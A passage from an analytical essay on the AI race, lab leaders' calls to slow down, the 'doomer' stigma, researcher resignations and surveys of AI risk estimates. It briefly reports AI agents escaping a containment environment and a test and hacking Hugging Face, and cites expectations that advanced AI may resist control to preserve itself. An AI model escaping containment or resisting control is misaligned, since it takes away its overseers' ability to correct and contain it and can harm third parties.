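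More competitors make trust harder. If A had four rivals and thought each was 90 per cent likely, independently of the others, to keep an agreement, the chance that all four would keep it would be only about 66 per cent, and with the same payoffs A would race.

Information about a rival's progress can do harm, though. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can gain speed by skimping on safety, and found that the danger grew when teams knew more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Inspectors might therefore do better to confirm that each lab is keeping its promises without revealing its progress.

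### What lab leaders have said and done

In November 2025, OpenAI warned of "potentially catastrophic" risks from superintelligence while continuing to work towards it (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*). Two months later, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", according to Quartz.

In 2026 the leaders began to ask for a slower race. In July more than 1,200 lab employees, including some senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories were self-selected and did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but the statement suggests that many people at the labs would accept a joint one. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no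 lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

On 12 September Amodei published his call to slow down, and Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. Amodei also wanted a waiver from US antitrust law, which can forbid such coordination between competitors (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

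Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or unrestrained Chinese projects would overtake them. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. In terms of the second table, this questions whether slowing down alone is as bad as −16. If it were worth 0, A would need to be only 36 per cent sure that B would slow down too before doing so itself.

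Both companies made new proposals on 30 November. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen over time, but a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

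OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki had proposed the measure the week before and published OpenAI's scores. But perplexity is a weak guide to some abilities, such as carrying out a long task, and a lab that wanted to avoid a limit might find ways to make its model's score understate its capability.

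As Constantin also points out, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the post, considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. These omissions matter because, in the two tables, labs that care only about income need a penalty to make them comply, and labs that also fear a disaster need a reason to believe that their rivals are complying.

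Leaders lose little by endorsing a slower pace, and a slowdown that applied equally to everyone would suit whichever company was ahead. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. Actual delays are better evidence of a company's willingness to slow down. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from the environment meant to contain it. This pause and Anthropic's six weeks show that a lab can slow down alone for a short time, but not that either company would give up its leading position.

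### How these reasons differ from e/acc

A researcher who expects mass unemployment and a one-in-ten chance of extinction may do the same work as an e/acc supporter, but the supporter thinks faster AI makes the world better. Marc Andreessen dismissed the permanent underclass as a "crazy idea", but many of the people Sun spoke to feared something like it and joined or stayed at the labs partly for that reason.

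People with these different motives would probably change their conduct for different reasons. A techno-determinist who already accepts the danger would not stop because of more evidence for it, but she might if she believed her rivals would stop too. She would welcome an enforceable agreement between the labs, which most e/acc supporters would oppose. Someone who joined a lab to escape the underclass might care more about whether the public will share in AI's profits. Sun half-jokes that Americans need a large gold cheque from Trump and OpenAI. A credible promise of such a payment would give a doctoral student at Berkeley one less reason to leave her programme early.

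## Status, labels and shared social life

A researcher who joins a lab to escape the permanent underclass can state and defend her reason. Her social circle can also influence her without giving her a reason. If people she admires roll their eyes at talk of extinction, she may stop mentioning it or give up a plan to work on safety, although nobody has shown her that she is wrong. Critics of the Bay Area AI scene blame this pressure on mocking labels, the rewards for being provocative, friendships that overlap with jobs, and the silence of people with doubts.

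### "Doomer" as an insult

The word "doomer" is older than the AI debate, and in the 2000s it meant someone who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial civilisation. Jasmine Sun has written that it is now the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. She told 80,000 Hours that it hurts there because many people across the region's otherwise divided factions firmly believe that technological progress is good and has made people richer and freer. Accelerationists use the word to place anyone who wants to slow or regulate AI outside that consensus, as the sort of person who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution and kept everyone on farms.

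The comparison is unfair, since someone can welcome steam engines and vaccines and still fear one particular technology. The insult can still work if newcomers notice whom people are laughing at.

Sun thinks the main effect is on what young people do with their lives, especially whether they work on safety or on capabilities (making models more powerful). Even a small effect could matter because far fewer people work on safety. If 100 of 1,000 graduates would have chosen safety and the insult leads 20 of them to choose capabilities instead, safety loses a fifth of its recruits, while capabilities gains about 2 per cent.

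Those numbers are invented, and Sun doesn't offer real ones. The career changes she describes in most detail, such as those of the Berkeley students who cut short their doctorates, had more to do with money than with embarrassment. A better test would be to ask students who had considered safety work why they turned it down, though few people like to admit changing careers to avoid being teased.

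Sun says the stigma is strongest among venture-backed start-ups and their investors, who make up most of the technology industry. It is weaker at the frontier labs, where many employees are "doomers" themselves and technical safety researchers have funding and their colleagues' respect. Most people who work on capabilities also want their models to be aligned, partly because unaligned models are hard to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is one of the most vocal people warning about AI's dangers. Sun says that with allies like these, a safety researcher can tolerate some mockery from Marc Andreessen.

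She worries more about journalists and policy researchers who take AI risk seriously and work outside the labs. Many reporters felt cheated by the promises of the cryptocurrency boom, and they suspect that talk of extinction is another sales pitch. Sun has heard senior media figures dismiss Tarbell fellows, whose fellowship supports reporting on AI, as shills for Anthropic. Founders may therefore mock these people for opposing the technology industry, and editors may mock them for believing its publicity. Their jobs pay less than lab jobs and offer less professional community, so the mockery may do them more damage.

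### The word in Washington

In 2023, Andreessen wrote about people "paid to be doomers". According to Sun, Andreessen and David Sacks later made the word an effective political attack in Washington by tying AI safety to "woke" politics and to earlier attempts to regulate technology over discrimination and labour rights. Many Republicans already resented what they saw as censorship by social media companies. Sun says that on the right, an interest in AI safety came to look like a wish to have Facebook remove conservative posts. The two have almost nothing to do with each other, but a senator who associates "doomers" with censorship may never learn enough about AI safety to see that.

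Sacks used similar language in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). He also suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). "Panic" and "doomer" both describe the worried person's state of mind, so a politician can use either word without discussing whether developers can control their models.

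The insult has not stopped politicians from taking an interest. Sun visited Washington in early February 2026 and again in late March. On the second trip, she found that people who had doubted whether policymakers took AI seriously now saw policymakers responding to worried voters. Politicians are harder to embarrass about a view once many voters share it. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had championed the failed ban on state AI regulation, called Coxon's posts "scary as hell".

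### Vice signalling

Some founders try to gain status by advertising disregard for caution or convention, which Sun calls *vice signalling*. Her examples are Mechanize, a start-up that says it wants to automate all human labour, and Cluely, which sells an AI assistant with the slogan "Cheat on everything". The show notes for The Atlantic's *What Do the People Building AI Believe?* (2026), a podcast episode with Sun, describe a wider turn towards "Trump style" marketing that puts provocation first.

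An outrageous slogan brings free publicity. Investors can also take it as a sign that the founder doesn't mind offending strangers, and so may be less likely to back down when a regulator or newspaper complains. Cluely is an example of how this can attract investment. Its co-founder Roy Lee had built a tool for cheating in job interviews while a student at Columbia University, which suspended him. In June 2025 Andreessen Horowitz led a $15 million investment in the company.

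Mechanize is a less clear case. Its founders came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and they have argued at length that automating all work would make people enormously richer. If they believe that, they are advertising what they consider a virtue. An outsider can't easily tell whether someone sincerely holds a shocking belief or adopted it for its shock value.

Neither slogan is about extinction. Cluely's success shows that an investor will reward a founder who breaks rules about cheating. To connect this with attitudes to catastrophic risk, Sun must assume that young people who learn to admire rule-breaking will also come to see safety work as timid. That is plausible for someone choosing between a daring start-up and an alignment research job, but less so for a researcher at a lab where colleagues admire caution and where, as Sun points out, executives may exaggerate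 their concern about safety to impress the staff.

### Housemates, parties and shared words

Rationalists and effective altruists have lived together in group houses in Berkeley for years. By 2023, so many AI founders had moved into shared "hacker houses" around San Francisco's Hayes Valley that people nicknamed the area "Cerebral Valley". Sun's interviewer at 80,000 Hours described an AI community whose members often live together, read the same books, go to the same parties and use the same jargon. Sun agreed that this insularity was a big part of the gap between the industry and the public. For example, AI researchers tend to assume everyone would like to live forever, but many people wouldn't.

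One household shows how closely work and private life can overlap. When Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, shared a house with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The two researchers also advised Open Philanthropy. The critics worry that someone in such a house who decided her employer was dangerous would also be criticising her friends. If she resigned, she might also have to find a new home.

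Shared social life probably makes it harder to break with a group of close friends, but easier to leave an employer when the group leaves too. Dario and Daniela Amodei, for example, left OpenAI with a group of colleagues and founded Anthropic with them. They each gave up a job but kept working with many of the same people.

*Please Scan Me* is Haley Moller's first-hand account of the founders' side of the scene. Moller, a writer, moved to San Francisco in September 2025 when an AI safety company hired her boyfriend. She describes a party that October in a Russian Hill house with a roof deck and an ocean view, where the guests were mostly young male founders in fleeces and expensive hoodies. One guest, whom she calls Garrett, held up a QR code for his LinkedIn profile and told her she could scan him. The host, a rich man in his late sixties, had posted a question on a wall about whether AI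 could grant immortality, and guests answered on sticky notes. When Moller talked about using AI to help children learn, she felt that being earnest was like "showing up to a knife fight with a handwritten poem".

Moller noticed that the guests called almost everything a "layer". Garrett was building "the conversational layer" for companies, which meant software to replace call-centre workers. The phrase let him describe his business without mentioning the people who would lose their jobs. Moller asked how he felt about replacing them. "They don't like those jobs anyway," he said. "We're doing them a favor." People who worry about AI have their own shorthand. The abbreviation "p(doom)" makes it easy to ask a stranger over drinks how likely AI is to kill everyone.

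Moller's essay is comic, and she probably edited the dialogue for effect. The party she describes was for founders and investors rather than lab researchers, and the guests talked about jobs and immortality, not extinction. The essay is better evidence of what embarrassed people at one party than of what they thought about risk.

The evidence is firmer on what happens when like-minded people talk mainly to each other. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants privately recorded their opinions on a climate treaty, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. They then discussed these subjects in small groups with people from their own city and recorded their opinions again. On average the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative,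 and opinions within each group became more alike. Psychologists call this *group polarisation*. It happens partly because people hear more arguments for the side they already favour, and partly because they want to compare well with the rest of the group.

The participants gave their final answers privately, so they were not just being polite. But each group met only once, and the experiment can't show whether the change lasted. People at a lab also read technical evidence and meet colleagues who disagree with them. If the result does carry over, a house full of accelerationists should become less worried about AI, and a house full of safety researchers more worried. Hamiel (2026) alleges the second effect in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*. He calls Coxon's prediction of extinction "preposterous" and thinks Coxon has been "huffing the fumes" of the AI world for too long.

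### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining (the first and longest stage of training a model), announced on Twitter that he had left Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives". He said that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

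Some of Coxon's colleagues quickly agreed with him. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes more warnings from people at DeepMind and OpenAI. In its much blander official statement, Anthropic referred to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to paddo. Five days after the resignation, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO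 Dario Amodei* (2026) also quotes him saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

Earlier resignations had attracted less attention. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, left in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. By paddo's count, Leike's post had about 6 million views and Sharma's about 1 million, while Coxon's had 169 million within five days.

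The blogger credits the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon wrote. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, puts more weight on timing. OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the public was already anxious about data centres and jobs. Three resignations are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and both may be right.

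Zvi Mowshowitz called the response a "preference cascade", in which people reveal views they had kept to themselves once they see others doing so. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in one person's willingness to act can stop such a process. For example, a company might have 100 employees with the same doubts. The first will speak whatever the others do, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, until all 100 have spoken. If the second employee instead waits for two people to speak, and everyone else is as before, only the first speaks. An observer might then conclude that hardly any of the staff were worried, although they had the same doubts in both cases. The muted response to Sharma therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's staff were less worried in February than in September.

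Some employees risked losing money, as well as embarrassment, if they spoke out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the policy after Vox exposed it. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed it anonymously. By July 2026, more than 1,200 lab employees had signed the statement asking the government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Speaking up had become much easier even before Coxon resigned.

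### What the objections to Coxon show

Critics of Coxon pointed out that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted, and that several accounts that follow AI policy shared his posts almost immediately. This suggests he planned the announcement, as people who resign in protest often do. It doesn't show that he or Hubinger misrepresented what they believed.

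Others suspected a publicity stunt for Anthropic. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns OpenAI shares, however. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do later, so his account is better evidence of his colleagues' fears than of any misconduct.

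The AI critic Gary Marcus interprets him in much the same way. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he rejects the forecast of extinction but values the posts for what they show about thinking inside the two labs. He also complains that people "apparently on the right" were spreading false claims about Coxon's career, including about how long he had worked at Anthropic.

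It is less clear how much anyone had been hiding. The heads of the main labs signed a public statement about extinction in 2023, and Amodei gave his 25 per cent figure on the record in 2025. Coxon wrote that at Anthropic "the stakes are well-understood". If so, his colleagues did not need a viral post to learn that their coworkers were afraid. Softened public language would have misled outsiders much more than staff.

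The best-known experiments on conformity help explain why one person's dissent can matter. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked American students which of three lines matched another in length. People who answered alone were almost never wrong. In the group sessions, Asch had told everyone except one real participant to give the same wrong answer aloud in 12 of the 18 rounds. In those rounds the real participants went along with the group about 37 per cent of the time, although a quarter of them never did. When Asch arranged for one other person to answer correctly, participants made only about a quarter as many errors. They also made far fewer when they could write their answers in private, which means many of those who conformed had not changed their minds.

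Asch's students were among strangers and had nothing to lose by disagreeing. A lab employee who disagrees with her colleagues risks friendships and perhaps a promotion, and she can't measure the chance of extinction as she could the length of a line. Both differences should make conformity stronger at a lab than in Asch's experiment. But his result depended on a unanimous group, and the labs are not unanimous. An Anthropic employee who thinks the company is moving too fast can find colleagues who say so under their own names.

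People at Anthropic may therefore conform less in how dangerous they say AI is than in what they think a responsible person should do about it. Coxon told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people there justify continuing. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic and wrote that the company was trying its best.

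## Whether the scene changes views or attracts people who hold them

People in a group may agree because like-minded people joined it (*selection*) or because members changed one another's minds (*influence*). Evan Hubinger was writing about AI systems that might deceive their developers several years before he joined Anthropic, so he did not pick up his fear of AI there. Other people may have joined a lab unworried and become afraid, or joined afraid and calmed down. Critics of the Bay Area AI scene usually allege influence, but selection alone could produce much of what they describe, such as an office or a party where everyone seems to agree.

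### Why a snapshot cannot separate them

Suppose 1,000 graduates could work at AI labs, and 300 of them are worried about a catastrophe. The labs could end up with the same share of worried staff in at least three ways:

| | Worried graduates who join | Other graduates who join | What happens afterwards | Worried staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 30 of 300 | 210 of 700 | Nobody changes their mind | 30 of 240 |
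| Influence | 60 of 300 | 140 of 700 | 35 of the worried stop worrying | 25 of 200 |
| Departure | 60 of 300 | 140 of 700 | 40 of the worried resign | 20 of 160 |

The share is 12.5 per cent in every case, so no one could work out from a staff survey which process had produced it. The process matters to anyone who wants more worried people inside the labs. If the labs hired another 60 worried people, all 60 would stay worried under selection alone, but 35 would change their minds at the rate in the influence row.

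Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that following friends over time usually fails to show whether they influence each other or were already alike. They use the question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump because his friend Joey inspired him. But the two might be friends because they both love jumping off bridges, or because they met through a love of roller coasters, which comes from the same craving for thrills. They might also be standing on a bridge that is falling down, where jumping is safer than staying.

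The hardest explanation to rule out is an unmeasured trait that affects both whom people befriend and what they believe. Suppose two lab researchers, Ana and Ben, became friends partly because both are anxious by temperament, which nobody has measured. Ben starts talking about extinction in March and Ana starts in June. Ana's temperament could explain her worry even if they had never discussed AI, though it would look as if Ben had persuaded her. Ben's earlier opinion would still help predict hers, because his worry suggests that he is anxious and their friendship suggests that she is too. To rule this out, an investigator has to run an experiment or measure the traits that drive either the friendship or the opinion.

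Observers can also mistake imitation for the effect of a shared background. When Shalizi and Thomas simulated a choice that spread only by imitation, it became associated with a background trait that had no effect on it, because people with the same trait tended to be friends. Similarly, if physicists were less afraid of AI, an observer could attribute this to their training even if they had only copied one another.

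The collapsing bridge stands for a shared event. Friends often live through the same things, which can change them all at once. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this "environmental confounding". The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a likely example. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said developers might have to pace their work while society adapted. According to Fortune (2026), such incidents alarmed many researchers in the labs. If staff at several companies grew more worried that month, they may have persuaded one another, but they may also have each reacted to the same news.

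### What researchers told interviewers

Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 25 accepted. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The interviews, held in August and September 2025, concerned the possibility that AI will take over AI research and improve itself faster and faster. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of the lab staff saw a fairly clear path to this automation. The academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas, and they were more sceptical about explosive growth.

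The interviewees explained this divide in several ways. Some lab staff pointed to selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. Others described conditions that could change people's views. They regularly discussed self-improving AI, with their leaders' encouragement. According to one doctoral student, an academic who raised the same subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs had watched AI improve at first hand and had seen the sceptics' arguments fail one after another.

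These employees described managers who brought up the danger. If that influenced their views, it doesn't fit critics' usual complaint that lab culture makes danger easy to ignore. The academics also described pressure from their peers, but toward doubt, and one professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia".

A few interviewees compared regions. Some with experience of Germany and Britain said people there were more doubtful about explosive growth, and one doctoral student contrasted this doubt with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset". A professor from China said that people on the social network Weibo thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies mainly wanted to make money. These remarks fit the idea that the Bay Area is unusual, but each is one person's impression of a whole country or continent.

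The sample also leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Seven of the 25 had published on it, and ten came through recommendations or through contacts at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. One author devised the categories alone, and the team used Anthropic's Claude to sort the answers for its charts. A lab employee could also expect AI to speed up its own development and think the process will go well rather than end in disaster.

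For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) held 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. The three main debates they identified were how to build AI, whether to think of it as a tool or a mind, and whether to slow it down or speed it up. They map the arguments people use but do not measure who persuaded whom. They treat these arguments as circulating among professionals, journalists and the public. This is a useful corrective to the idea that the scene is sealed off, since even a lab employee whose housemates all agree also reads the news.

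### Surveys of researchers

The largest survey to ask AI researchers for the probability of extinction is three years old, a long time in this field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as human extinction. Each researcher also answered one of three direct questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment. A successionist could answer these without deciding whether the outcome would be bad. The median answers were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording.

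The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent among both industry researchers and academics. If companies attracted complacent people or made people complacent, the industry figure should have been lower. But this is weak evidence against the critics. "Industry" covers any company that employs AI researchers, not just the frontier labs, and industry's share of those who answered was only 61 per cent of its share of those who didn't. Selection and influence could also both be strong but cancel out, if worried people were keener to join companies and then calmed down once inside.

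The regional results don't suggest that alarm is centred in California. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10 per cent, against 5 per cent for those who took it in North America or Europe. But many people with Asian degrees work in the United States, so this is weak evidence of how views vary by where researchers live now.

Researchers who had thought more about the question gave a median of 9 per cent, and those who had thought little about it gave 5 per cent. In discussing a related result on the long-run effects of AI, Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about a subject may improve people's predictions, but that people may also think about it because they already worry.

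The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took the "AI-doomer" point of view. If many other sceptics did the same, the published figures overstate how worried the field is. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying participants $50 and describing the topic in their invitations only as the future of AI progress. Only 10 per cent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the subject did not dominate the results. But 85 per cent of the people contacted did not respond, and their views are unknown.

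In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had written AI papers. They asked, among other things, what one thing about AI worried respondents most, but did not ask for probabilities (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). About 7.6 per cent started the survey, and the final analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3 per cent of those invited. About 3 per cent of answers named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use, misuse, misinformation or jobs.

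This is consistent with the median of 5 per cent, because a researcher can think extinction has a one-in-twenty chance and still worry more about fake videos, which she sees every day. The answers suggest that most researchers rarely think about extinction, including those who would give it a substantial probability if asked.

In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, respondents who worked in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This is the clearest sign in these large surveys of the attitude critics attribute to the industry. But the survey was taken at a single point in time, and the difference could reflect whom companies hired, who chose to work there or the effect of working there. Over three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and O'Donovan and colleagues did not separate frontier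 labs from other companies.

### Experts and the public

Researchers are much more positive about AI than the public is. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 9 per cent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent in a 2023 survey of the British public. But both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

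Experts can be more pessimistic than the public about AI disasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from May and June 2026 by AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. One question asked how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. A person's opinion of AI need not match their forecast, since someone can expect such a disaster and still think AI worthwhile.

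The experts also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median was 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. Much of a person's risk estimate may therefore come from how fast they expect AI to improve. If two people accept both figures and think no other scenario possible, one who considers rapid progress 80 per cent likely should put the risk at 8.4 per cent, while one who considers it 20 per cent likely should put it at 3.6 per cent. Lab staff and academics who give different figures may likewise disagree more about the speed of progress, which people can partly check against each month's new models, than about how dangerous each kind of progress would be.

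These forecasts group lab employees with other experts. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separated employees of AI companies from academic economists, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030, only small declines in the share of people in the labour force, and economic growth of 2.5 per cent a year. The typical company employee therefore expected much less economic disruption than the researchers who told Jasmine Sun that few jobs would be left for an ordinary teenager, perhaps because the two were thinking about different periods. But agreement about growth and jobs doesn't imply agreement about the risk of extinction.

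Even surveys designed to be broad include few frontier lab staff. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts from 37 countries, only nine of whom worked at frontier AI companies. None of the surveys described here separately reports how likely staff at those companies think extinction is, or compares Bay Area researchers with those elsewhere.

### Whether hearing the arguments changes minds

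Severin Field, who led the 2025 interviews, had earlier surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025). Of the 1,090 people emailed, 111 responded (10 per cent). Respondents fell into two clusters. Those in the first saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that developers could simply switch off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those in the second saw future AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Even so, 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

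The least worried people were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety. Sixty-three per cent of respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety advocates should start by teaching such concepts, which would help if ignorance explains the lack of worry. But people who are already worried have more reason to look the concepts up, and some experts may have met the arguments, found them weak and never learned the vocabulary.

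The comparison between professions covers too few people to add much. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. The averages are consistent with groups of only seven safety researchers and 14 industry staff, so the gap between industry and academia could easily be chance. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is far too big to be chance, but most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which may have chosen worried applicants or made them more worried.

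A public event at Harvard in March 2026 offers more direct evidence of influence, because the organisers questioned the same people before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Between the two surveys, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and took questions from the floor. Among the 89 people with matched answers, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

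Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Those who had heard only a little about the subject raised theirs by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points for those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. An hour of argument can evidently change what newcomers report, at least on the same evening.

The study had no comparison group, so we don't know how much the answers would have changed after an unrelated lecture. Kestin and Soares did not question the audience again weeks later, when the effect might have faded. Forty people answered only the first questionnaire, and if they left because the talk had failed to convince them, the average rise overstates the talk's effect. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The polling was anonymous, which reduces the pressure to agree with a speaker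 but doesn't remove it.

Selection seems to have mattered more than the talk. The audience arrived with an average estimate of 50.5 per cent, whereas researchers who answered much the same question in 2023 averaged 16.2 per cent. That 34-point gap is over five times the 6.4 points by which the audience's average rose during the evening. The comparison is rough, because Kestin and Soares added the condition about unimpeded companies and AI had advanced since 2023. Still, people who choose to attend a talk about how AI may kill everyone are not a typical group.

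The result is hard to apply to a lab. Most lab employees have already heard the arguments, as had the attendees whose views barely changed. But employees also hear their colleagues' opinions for years, whereas the Harvard audience heard Soares for one evening.

### Tolerance and conduct

Nearly all of this evidence concerns risk estimates. Grace and colleagues came closest to measuring risk tolerance when they asked researchers what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 39 per cent faster progress. Since the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent, many evidently combine a serious risk estimate with a wish for faster progress. They may tolerate a lot of risk, think that delay wouldn't reduce it, or be unwilling to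 lose the benefits.

About half of the researchers in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues agreed that AGI is inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent). This would fit the worried techno-determinists whom Sun described, but these group differences don't show that the same people held both attitudes. None of these surveys measured how large a chance of extinction people would accept in return for a stated benefit.

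The statement about a slowdown that lab employees signed in July 2026 offers some evidence on conduct. A copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, including 533 from staff at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic accounted for almost half, although Google employs many times more people.

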